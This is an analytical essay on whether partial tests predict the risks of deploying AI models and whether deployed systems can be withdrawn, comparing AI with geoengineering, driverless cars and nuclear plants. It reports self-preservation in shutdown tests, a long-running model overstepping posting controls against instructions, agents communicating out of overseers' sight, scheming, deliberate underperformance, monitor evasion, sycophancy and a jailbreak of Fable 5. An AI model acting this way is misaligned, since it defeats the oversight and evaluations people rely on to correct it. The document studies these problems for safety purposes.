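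Developers can also use the forecast tail to estimate the chance of at least one failure across all queries. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause one. If people send 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then measured the actual value. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 72 per cent of the time across all settings. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for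 a simpler statistical method. For safety, it is better to guess too high than too low.

Jones and colleagues also tried the forecasting method on misconduct by the model itself. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health or sales assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid a shutdown or move its own parameters elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They caution that a model's choices in a quiz may not match what it does when it is free to act.

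A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is far better than the rule of three alone, which gives only an upper limit. The method also rests on strong assumptions. The researchers drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same pool, whereas real users find new uses for a model and real attackers change their approach when one fails. The method also requires the tail to have taken its final shape within the test sample. The largest simulated deployment was about a thousand times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries a day is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the pattern would continue that far, which is plausible, but nobody has checked.

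Testers must also decide in advance which behaviour to count. The method can show that a model will eventually give instructions for making chlorine gas, but it can't predict behaviour the testers didn't choose to count, such as when OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour getting past the controls on where it could post.

### Testing climate engineering below full scale

Climate engineers cannot run thousands of trials of solar geoengineering, because they have only one planet. The technique would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with a haze of fine droplets in the stratosphere like the one a large volcanic eruption leaves. In 2010 some climate scientists argued that only full-scale use could test it.

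"A Test for Geoengineering?" (2010) argued that natural variation in the weather would hide the effect of a small test of cooling the planet with sulphur dioxide. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put about 20 million tonnes of the gas into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C. Eruptions of about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes in 2008 and 2009 had no detectable effect on the climate. To get a clear signal, engineers might have to inject about 5 million tonnes every year for a decade. In simulations, injections on that scale also reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect the food and water supplies of more than 2 billion people.

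The other reason was that when engineers keep adding sulphur to an existing haze, the droplets should grow larger than volcanic ones and reflect less sunlight for their weight. A brief release into clean air would not show how much larger they would grow, because the growth depends on that haze.

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, calculated how much a smaller test could show. They used a climate model to simulate 500-year periods in which sunlight rose and fell in regular cycles of 2 to 64 years. The proposed test would switch the cooling on and off every few years, because a repeating pattern is easier to detect than a steady change, which researchers might confuse with ordinary global warming. The longer the test runs, the more the random variation averages out.

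The relative uncertainty of the result, as one standard deviation, is 1/(*s* × *u* × √*N*). Here *N* is the length of the test in years, and *u* is its strength in watts per square metre, the unit in which scientists measure changes to the Earth's energy balance. The signal-to-noise ratio *s* expresses how clearly the effect stands out from natural variation. It is 0.83 for the average temperature of the globe but only 0.27 for rainfall over India. A test of 1 watt per square metre, about a quarter of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, would have to last this long:

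| What researchers want to measure | Years to come within 50 per cent | Years to come within 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Global average temperature | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature over India | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall over India | 55 | 219 |

A test at half the strength takes four times as long, but researchers do not need an accurate measurement to rule out the worst outcomes. MacMynowski and colleagues calculated that a ten-year test at 0.4 watts per square metre, about a tenth of full strength, would be enough to say with 90 per cent confidence that the temperature response was no more than 1.5°C above the measured value. This is the response over several decades to a doubling of carbon dioxide, or to the cooling that would cancel it. Estimates at the time put the response between 1°C and 3°C.

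Results from a short or small test also have to hold for longer and larger use. In the model, the size of the test mattered little for global averages, which changed almost in proportion to the change in sunlight. Changes in local rainfall were less proportional. Duration mattered much more. The land cools faster than the sea, which affects the monsoon, so the change in Indian rainfall for each degree of global cooling could be about seven times larger in a two-year cycle than in sustained use. A brief test would therefore make the side effects look far worse than they would be in sustained use, as volcanic eruptions do. Slow changes, such as shifts in ocean circulation, would not appear at all.

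The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. MacMynowski and colleagues concede that a test with effects large enough to detect worldwide "could accurately be described as sub-scale deployment", and they leave droplet growth out of their calculation. They show that a decade of partial use could rule out some bad outcomes for global temperature but could not show how rainfall would change for Indian farmers, which is one of the things people would most need to know before full-scale use. In most of the world, detecting even a temperature change in a region a few hundred kilometres across would take more than 50 years. If governments wanted the option of full-scale use by 2050, they would have to begin testing decades earlier or decide without the results.

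Climate researchers know the physics well enough to write a formula for how much more they would learn from a bigger or longer test, but AI developers have no comparable formula for how a model's behaviour changes as its abilities grow.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Language models increasingly violate this assumption because they can often tell when a scenario is artificial. In one test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, an automated auditor tried to make the model agree blindly with its political views. After a few exchanges the model answered, "I think you're testing me". Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that the model often recognised when it was being tested, and that this could affect its safety. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s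 being tested* reports that it called out the evaluators or refused to answer in about 13 per cent of cases, much more often than earlier models.

A model's remark that it is being tested does not show whether recognising the test changed its behaviour. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found patterns representing ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", which had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests less and in some cases misbehaved more, so part of its good conduct had depended on recognising the tests. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected an innocent explanation, that a model pays more attention to its ethical principles when it notices a test. Whether or not that is right, the test results would overstate how well the model behaves in use.

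OpenAI met the same difficulty when it tried to train models not to misbehave. With Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, it measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training cut the rate from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in another. OpenAI warned that rare but serious failures remained, and that the models might have improved partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

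Newer models show a stronger ability to recognise tests. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November and quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra" and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects that OpenAI's later models will always know when they are being tested unless the company changes course.

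The 13 and 41.1 per cent figures come from different tests and counting methods, so comparing them does not show a trend. OpenAI's comparison of its own two models is better evidence of a rise. All such figures are probably too low, because researchers mainly count what a model writes, and a model can recognise a test without writing about it.

Test results become much less reliable as the share of tests a model recognises approaches 100 per cent. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in use. If it recognises 41 per cent of tests, the measured rate of misconduct is 59 per cent of the true rate, a modest error. If it recognises 99 per cent, the measured rate is a hundredth of the true one. Of 10,000 tests that find no misconduct, only 100 would then be informative, so the rule of three would give an upper limit on the true rate of 3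 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. At a billion uses a day, that limit allows up to 30 million failures a day. This calculation is too optimistic if the model most easily recognises tests of extreme misconduct, which tend to be the most contrived.

One OpenAI result shows how rarity and recognition combine. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. If the test had 100 trials, the true rate for Astra could still be 3 per cent. If Astra recognised half of the trials as tests and stayed within its target for that reason, the rate could be 6 per cent. The drop from 48 per cent is much too large for rarity to explain, but recognition could explain some of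 it. OpenAI later added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

A model's recognition that it is being tested can also distort tests of its abilities, where a low score is reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Mowshowitz's best explanation is that the model sensed the tests and in effect held back. This is unconfirmed, because differences between the two sets of tests might also account for the gap. But OpenAI did find that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when pushed to evade its monitors.

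Developers can close this gap by suppressing the model's internal recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, though they can suppress only the patterns they have found. They can also monitor the model in real use, where there is no test to recognise, although GPT-6 Astra has become harder to monitor through its written reasoning. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reports that Astra was more likely to disguise that reasoning, but could not yet do so consistently on complicated problems. According to Forkast, monitors that look only at actions worked better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

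Testers can also make tests out of real work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the most promising of the three approaches because ordinary tasks should be harder for a model to tell from real use. But they seldom offer the unusual opportunities in which a rare and serious failure would happen.

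### Failures that need a crowd

Some failures appear only when many copies or many users act at once. Häfele pointed out that joining the parts of a reactor creates conditions that no component test included. In AI, the parts can be identical copies of one model that behave differently together because they can communicate.

Suppose each copy of an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way round some restriction. Testers who run 1,000 copies separately should see about one failure and estimate a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. Now suppose the copies share a message board, and every copy adopts any method it finds there. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one copy finds a method, and if one does, they all use it. The average failure rate per copy rises from 0.1 per cent to 63 per cent, although each copy's own chance of finding a method is still 1 in 1,000.

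The Hugging Face break-in had some of these features. OpenAI had designed the test to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on unintended communication between agents, including tests of whether the model looks for other agents' messages.

Human users also interact. Jones and colleagues modelled attackers who do not learn from one another, but someone who finds a query that can get past a model's safeguards can publish it. If the query succeeds 1 per cent of the time and a million people each try it once, the model will give about 10,000 harmful answers. The test may have included that query, but only as one among thousands.

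Driverless cars can fail together without communicating, because they run the same software. A road layout that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next, which may be why several Waymo cars entered the same road closure. A mistake by one human driver is a much weaker predictor of what the driver behind will do. Counting crashes per mile treats each mile as a separate trial, so it can understate the chance of many failures in one place on one day.

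The most direct remedy is to test groups of increasing size. In the message board example, the average failure rate would be 0.1 per cent for an agent alone, 1 per cent in a group of ten and 9.5 per cent in a group of a hundred, so testers would see the rise long before they reached a thousand. But if they stopped at a hundred, they would miss an effect that appears only in larger groups, such as agents that join an attack only after 200 others have.

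Developers can also prevent copies from communicating, which makes a test of one copy a better guide to the behavior of many. This works in testing and training, but many customers want agents that cooperate, and a developer cannot isolate its agents from those of other companies once both operate on the open internet. This gap has the fewest published measurements of the four.

### What evidence would settle the question

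A record of forecasts made before release and checked afterwards would be the most useful evidence. A developer would publish the rate at which it expected each kind of misconduct, and later the rate its monitors observed. OpenAI already does much of this work, since it simulates internal tasks before release and monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. If forecasts stayed within a factor of ten of the observed rates for several models in a row, while use grew a thousandfold, developers would have good reason to trust partial tests for those kinds of failure. Monitors miss some misconduct, so someone outside the company would also need to plant known violations and count how many the monitors caught.

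To check whether an AI model acts differently when it recognises a test, researchers could compare its behaviour on matching tasks in tests and in real use. They could then suppress its signs of recognition and see whether its behaviour in the tests changed. A large difference in either comparison would show that results from that kind of test do not carry over to real use. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that they do, because the model might recognise tests in ways researchers cannot yet detect.

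Climate researchers can check their models against future volcanic eruptions. MacMynowski and colleagues note that eruptions are a poor guide to rainfall under a sustained haze, but that models that reproduced the effects of an eruption would deserve more confidence. For driverless cars, the evidence would be a separate count of miles for each new setting, starting from zero on freeways.

None of these records could include an unrecoverable failure. To predict one, researchers would have to show that milder failures predict unrecoverable ones, and explain why the relationship should still hold when a system has opportunities that no test gave it. Jones and colleagues' method comes closest, because it uses near misses to predict failures that have not yet happened. So far it has predicted only failures that researchers could cause without serious harm.

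## Can a deployed system be withdrawn?

When partial tests miss a danger, the harm can be limited only if the system can be withdrawn, and withdrawal is often incomplete. A developer may be able to switch off a model within hours but not recall copies of it, erase methods others have learned from it, or undo habits its users have formed. A system might also resist being switched off. These obstacles have separate causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

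### Copies

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its AI model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and so gave up the power to switch it off. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without Moonshot's permission and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. If Moonshot asked 10,000 people to delete their copies and 9,990 did, the other ten could still use the model and pass it on.

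Copies of some models become less worrying with age, because defenders improve and better models replace them. A model that helps people find flaws in today's software will be less useful to attackers once engineers have fixed those flaws. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be just as dangerous in ten years.

### Knowledge

People can also keep what they learn from a system after its developer withdraws it. A harmless example came in 2026 from OpenAI's long-running model, which was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the small model's parameters. It posted the schedule, called PowerCool, publicly against its instructions.

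OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it. Six successive record entries cited the post, together cutting the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One came from a test of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had read the post, adopted the method and credited it, so the idea had passed from one company's AI model to another's before people could withdraw it.

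A dangerous method could spread in the same way, and it would be even harder to recall than a model, because people can use it without keeping a file. Methods that require rare skills or equipment spread more slowly, but every contestant already had the skills and equipment to try PowerCool.

### Dependence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives language models in secondary schools as an example of a technology that people may be unable to abandon. Schools might come to rely on the models before discovering that they harm learning. By then, teachers might have rebuilt their courses around the models, and pupils might never have learned to write without them.

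Acemoglu and Lensman treat irreversibility as a probability. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a more productive new one, which may turn out to be harmful. If it does, each sector that has switched has a probability η of being unable to go back. Society should adopt the technology in a sector only if

yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

where *μ* is the current probability that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if so, and *L* is the total future loss in a sector that cannot switch back.

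Suppose a sector produces 100 units of value a year with the old technology and 120 with the new one. If the new technology proves harmful, it also does 180 units of damage a year, so a sector that cannot go back is 160 units a year worse off than before. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, and ignoring growth, the total future loss is 3,200 units. If *μ* × *λ* is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is 32 × *η* units a year. The gain is 20 units a year, so adoption is worthwhile if *η*, the chance of being stuck, is below 62.5 per cent. If the damage were ten times greater, *η* would have to be below about 6 per cent.

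The model gives each sector a fixed chance of being stuck with the technology, but that chance probably rises as people use the technology more. Collingridge had the same worry about technologies in general.

Users can also become attached to a system. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, some because their work depended on GPT-4o and others because they liked its warmth or regarded it as a companion. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would retire the model again because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, despite further protests.

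Users' dependence on the model delayed its retirement by six months but did not prevent it, because OpenAI could switch it off at any time. OpenAI was not responding to an urgent danger, and users might have been more willing to accept a withdrawal for safety. But if the evidence of danger were disputed, a company would face similar pressure to keep a model running.

### Resistance by the system itself

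An AI system might also try to prevent people from withdrawing it. The argument is that a system can rarely achieve its goal once it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one would have a reason to avoid this whatever its goal, even if it had no wish to survive for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this argument when they warn that a system able to overpower people may resist correction.

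In artificial tests, models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down or threatened people who planned to replace them. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had argued for its continued existence in fictional scenarios. The model strongly preferred ethical means, but it misbehaved when the researchers left it no other option. Such tests are weak evidence of how often a model would resist withdrawal in ordinary use, because researchers design them to provoke resistance and a model may recognise that they are artificial.

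In real use, OpenAI's long-running model got round restrictions to finish its tasks. The company's account of the pause does not mention the model trying to prevent it. The two kinds of behaviour may still be related, since a model that works around whatever stops it from finishing a task might also try to get round a shutdown. If it succeeded, it could become impossible to withdraw, even if it ran only on its developer's servers.

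### Withdrawals of AI models

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and led it to encourage some users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a small user trial, although some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

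OpenAI could reverse the update in four days because it ran the model itself and still had the earlier version. Users had also had little time to come to depend on the new one. The company could not undo whatever people had done on the model's advice.

In June 2026 the US government forced a larger withdrawal. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. On 12 June the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

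Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company said that a single narrow weakness should not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying that standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

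The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then it had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity.

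The withdrawal was possible because the models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, and because the government already had a legal power that took effect at once. Customers could return to the older models they had been using three days earlier. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it could look for misuse from before the withdrawal.

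The case is good evidence that a government can remove a leading model from use within a day, but weak evidence that doing so made anyone safer. If Anthropic's tests were right, people could do the same things with models that stayed online. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but it published the names of the models it tested, so other researchers could check. A government that can easily withdraw a model will sometimes do so by mistake, and the harm will depend on how quickly people can correct it.

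Authorities can also withdraw permission for only some uses of a technology, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets.

### Nuclear plants and the cost of stopping late

Operators cannot return a power station to an earlier version, so the cost of a reversal depends heavily on when people decide to stop. West Germany's reactor at Kalkar was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce more fuel than it uses. Häfele had led the research project behind it from 1960, and construction began in 1973.

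By September 1982 the SNR 300 fast breeder project had spent DM 3.7 billion, and its expected cost had risen to DM 6.5 billion (about €3.3 billion at the official conversion rate). The new federal government reconsidered the project but continued it, partly because construction was so far advanced, according to Marth's *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder in the Ups and Downs* (1994). Stopping then would have saved up to DM 2.8 billion, minus the cost of cancelling contracts.

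The builders finished the breeder reactor at Kalkar in May 1985, after filling its cooling systems with about 1,100 tonnes of liquid sodium. By then the governing party in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that issued the permits, had turned against nuclear power. The state never allowed the operators to bring in the fuel or start the reactor, citing the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and doubts about how severe an accident at the plant could be. Marth, who had worked on the breeder programme and supported the plant, blames politics and reports that several expert bodies found no safety reason to refuse permission.

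Engineers could not safely drain the sodium from the unused reactor or let it solidify, because corrosion and stress might then damage the plant, so a crew kept the sodium circulating. From 1988, keeping the reactor ready cost DM 105 million a year, which the federal research ministry, the electricity companies and the manufacturer Siemens shared equally. They were paying for option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In May 1990 Germany's constitutional court confirmed that the federal government could give the state instructions on licensing, but the permits still did not come, and the funders gave up in March 1991.

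The buildings were not radioactive because nobody had loaded fuel. A Dutch investor bought the site in 1995 and turned it into an amusement park, which attracted about 600,000 visitors a year, according to Reuters' *Nuclear amusement park*.

Austria built a nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf but never started it. Construction began in 1972, and in a 1978 referendum 50.47 per cent of voters opposed putting the plant into operation. *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (Kirchhof, 2020), a comparative history, suggests that some of them supported nuclear power but wanted to bring down the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had promised to resign if he lost. The plant cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. Its owners later used it for spare parts for similar German reactors and to train engineers.

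About a month after the referendum, the Austrian parliament banned nuclear power production. Lifting the ban would have needed a two-thirds majority and another referendum, and the last attempt failed in 1985. The ban made the result of a vote decided by less than one percentage point very hard to reverse, even though the plant was still there.

Italy and Germany closed plants that were already working. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after Chernobyl, and by 1990 the country had closed its last reactors. The largest, at Caorso, had run commercially for only about five years. Operators still have to dismantle the radioactive parts of the closed plants, a job that the owners of Kalkar and Zwentendorf avoided because those plants never started up.

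The German government agreed with plant operators in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and in 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the deadlines. She reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* reports that the government agreed to pay €2.4 billion in compensation after a long legal battle. About €1.42 billion went to the Swedish company Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE, according to DW's *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout*. Part of the compensation was for investments that companies had made because of the 2010 extension, so changing course twice cost more than keeping to the 2002 plan would have.

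When Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima, coal plants and imported electricity made up most of the difference. *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, a study using hourly data from power plants, estimates the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from coal increased the risk of death. Even at the lower figure, one year of the phase-out probably cost more than all the compensation paid to the plants' owners. The cost of withdrawing a technology therefore depends on what replaces it.

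Germans now disagree about whether their closed nuclear plants could reopen. According to El Periódico's *Merz defiende que el adiós de Alemania a la energía nuclear es 'irreversible'* (2026), Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the nuclear exit "irreversible" in March 2026, although he agreed that Europe's retreat from nuclear power had been a strategic mistake. The exit was part of his coalition agreement. Three months later a group of former plant managers and other nuclear specialists told the government that a restart was technically feasible, as World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports. The managers are advocates and World Nuclear News is an industry outlet, but the managers and Merz may both be right, because engineers might be able to restart a reactor that no government is willing to license.

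Experience in Germany, Austria and Italy suggests that finishing a nuclear plant and never using it wastes the most money, because the construction spending produces no electricity. Closing a working plant wastes less of the original investment, but the country must then replace its electricity and deal with its waste. AI developers have an easier choice than the builders of Kalkar. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost its development spending and the expected sales, but it could keep the trained model without a crew to maintain it.

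### Legal powers to withdraw a model

Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it. If the Commission finds serious and well-supported grounds for concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. Developers who do not comply face fines of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

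These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties under the Act began. Developers of models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. National authorities have separate powers over AI systems built for particular uses. If they find that a system is dangerous and breaks the rules, they can order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

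Under the Act, withdrawal aims to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall aims to get systems that customers already have returned, taken out of service or disabled. A measure can meet either definition without succeeding. The Commission could therefore order the developer of an open-weight model to remove the files and tell users to stop using it, even though this would not delete the copies users had already downloaded.

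The law also mostly does not cover models that a company uses only internally, because its rules for general-purpose models generally apply once a developer puts a model on the European market. Several of the incidents at OpenAI in 2026 involved such internal models. An order from the Commission would also apply only in Europe, though the company could choose to withdraw the model everywhere.

The American order of June 2026 was faster but had fewer safeguards. It relied on export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreigners, so it targeted users by nationality even though the concern was a weakness in the model. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The European process comes closer to this, but an official evaluation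 would probably not have begun in the four days that the flattering version of GPT-4o was in use. For fast-moving problems, the developer's willingness to act is likely to matter more than the regulator's power.

### Ways to keep reversal possible

GPT-4o and Fable 5 could be withdrawn because they were hosted, meaning customers used them over the internet while the developers kept the weights. Hosting protects against uncontrolled copying only while nobody steals the weights. Competitors can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, so some of its abilities may survive after the developer switches it off.

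When a licence expires on a fixed date, the technology must stop unless somebody decides to continue it, whereas under an ordinary permit a worried authority must decide to stop it and defend that decision. The European Union approves genetically modified crops for at most ten years, after which the holder must apply again. Similarly, an AI developer could let customers run a model on their own machines with software that stops working unless the developer renews the licence. This would restrain an honest customer, but someone able to extract the weights could ignore the date. Expiry is also a weaker check once people rely on a technology, because they will press the authority to renew the licence.

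Keeping the old system running reduces dependence on the new one. When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to the older Opus 4.8, so customers still get an answer. Schools could keep some courses and exams that pupils complete without AI, which would also preserve teachers' ability to run them.

Acemoglu and Lensman's condition can be used to estimate the value of maintaining the old system. In the earlier example, the expected yearly loss was 32 units multiplied by the chance of being stuck. If maintaining the old system lowered that chance from 50 to 10 per cent, the expected loss would fall from 16 units a year to 3.2. Society should be willing to pay up to 12.8 units a year for this, almost two-thirds of the 20 units that the new technology adds. A company that bears little of the harm would pay much less, and might close the old system as soon as most customers had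 left.

The replacement must also be good enough to use. Germany had enough coal plants to replace much of its nuclear power, but burning more coal worsened air pollution. Storing old models costs AI developers little, far less than keeping spare power stations costs a country. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had released publicly. But running old models for customers takes computing power that the company could use for newer ones, so a preserved model might not be available at full scale when people needed to return to it.

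## Is more learned by deploying or by waiting?

Keeping an old system running makes it easier to abandon a new one, but it does not show whether people should abandon it. They can learn by deploying the new technology more widely, which reveals its harms faster but exposes people to them. Or they can learn by waiting, relying on research and the passage of time, which delays the benefits. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, and their advice depends mainly on whether learning requires use and whether people can undo that use.

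### Option value

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland but can never restore it. The farmland would be worth 100 units in this decade and 100 in the next. The forest is worth 60 units this decade. In the next, it is equally likely to be worth 240, if biologists find something valuable in it, or 20, if they do not. If the government has to decide now for both decades, it should clear the forest, because the farmland is worth 200 in total and the forest is worth 60 + 130, or 190, on average. But if it keeps the forest for a decade and then decides, it gets 60 units, followed by either 240 from the forest or 100 from farmland. That averages 230, 30 more than the best immediate decision.

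Those 30 units are the option value of keeping the forest for now. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry, according to *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis. Option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and a chance to learn. If biologists could never find out what the forest was worth, the government would gain nothing by waiting.

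Waiting can be the wrong choice even when all these conditions hold. If the farmland were worth 130 units a decade, clearing the forest at once would be worth 260 and waiting 245. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where postponing emission cuts may avoid spending on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary but lets warming build up. In Bostrom's argument about superintelligence, the irreversible harm from waiting is that people die before it can cure them.

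In the forest example, the government learns by waiting, because biologists can study the trees without felling them. An oil company, however, cannot be sure that there is oil under the seabed until it drills. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call these cases independent and dependent learning. They agree with their critics that if only development can produce the information, the case for some development becomes stronger. But they thought that scientists usually resolve doubts about environmental damage through research. Two more recent economic models disagree mainly about whether that is also true of AI.

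### If time is enough

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology and may get stuck with it. They assume that learning depends only on time. If the technology is harmful, this becomes apparent at a rate *λ* per year, however many sectors use it. Each year without a disaster therefore makes people more confident that the technology is safe. If *μ* is the current probability that it is harmful, the odds *μ*/(1 − *μ*) are multiplied by e^(−*λt*) after *t* years without a disaster.

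In their numerical example, the chance of harm is 20 per cent at the start, and a harmful technology takes 20 years on average to reveal itself. Half of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. The yearly damage in a sector would be between one and five times what the technology produces there. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the new one, which starts no better, improves by 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. Their formula gives the following path if no disaster occurs:

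| Years from the start | Remaining chance of harm | Share of sectors using a technology that improves by 2.6 per cent a year | Share of sectors using one that improves by 3.8 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 per cent | 0 | under 1 per cent |
| 20 | 8 per cent | 3 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 30 | 5 per cent | 29 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 40 | 3 per cent | 78 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 50 | 2 per cent | all | 58 per cent |
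| 60 | 1 per cent | all | all |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage and speeding up as the risk falls. Adoption of a faster-growing technology should start slightly earlier but take longer. It takes longer partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the technology's value in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of the total.

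That result holds only if the damage is larger than the output. If the damage is smaller, the technology is worth having in the long run even after a disaster, and faster growth becomes a reason to adopt it sooner. The size of the damage is seldom known in advance. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that any chance of large damage makes the best delay longer, even if the expected damage is small.

Private companies would move too early because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt the technology in the wrong order, since the sectors where it could hurt society most are not always those where it could hurt companies most. A social media company could profit from disinformation that harmed democracy, for example. A government could prevent the worst of this by closing the most dangerous sectors to the technology until the risk had fallen.

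The long delays result largely from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old. Even so, with these numbers, even the safest sector should use the new technology immediately only if it is at least 25 per cent more productive than the old from the start.

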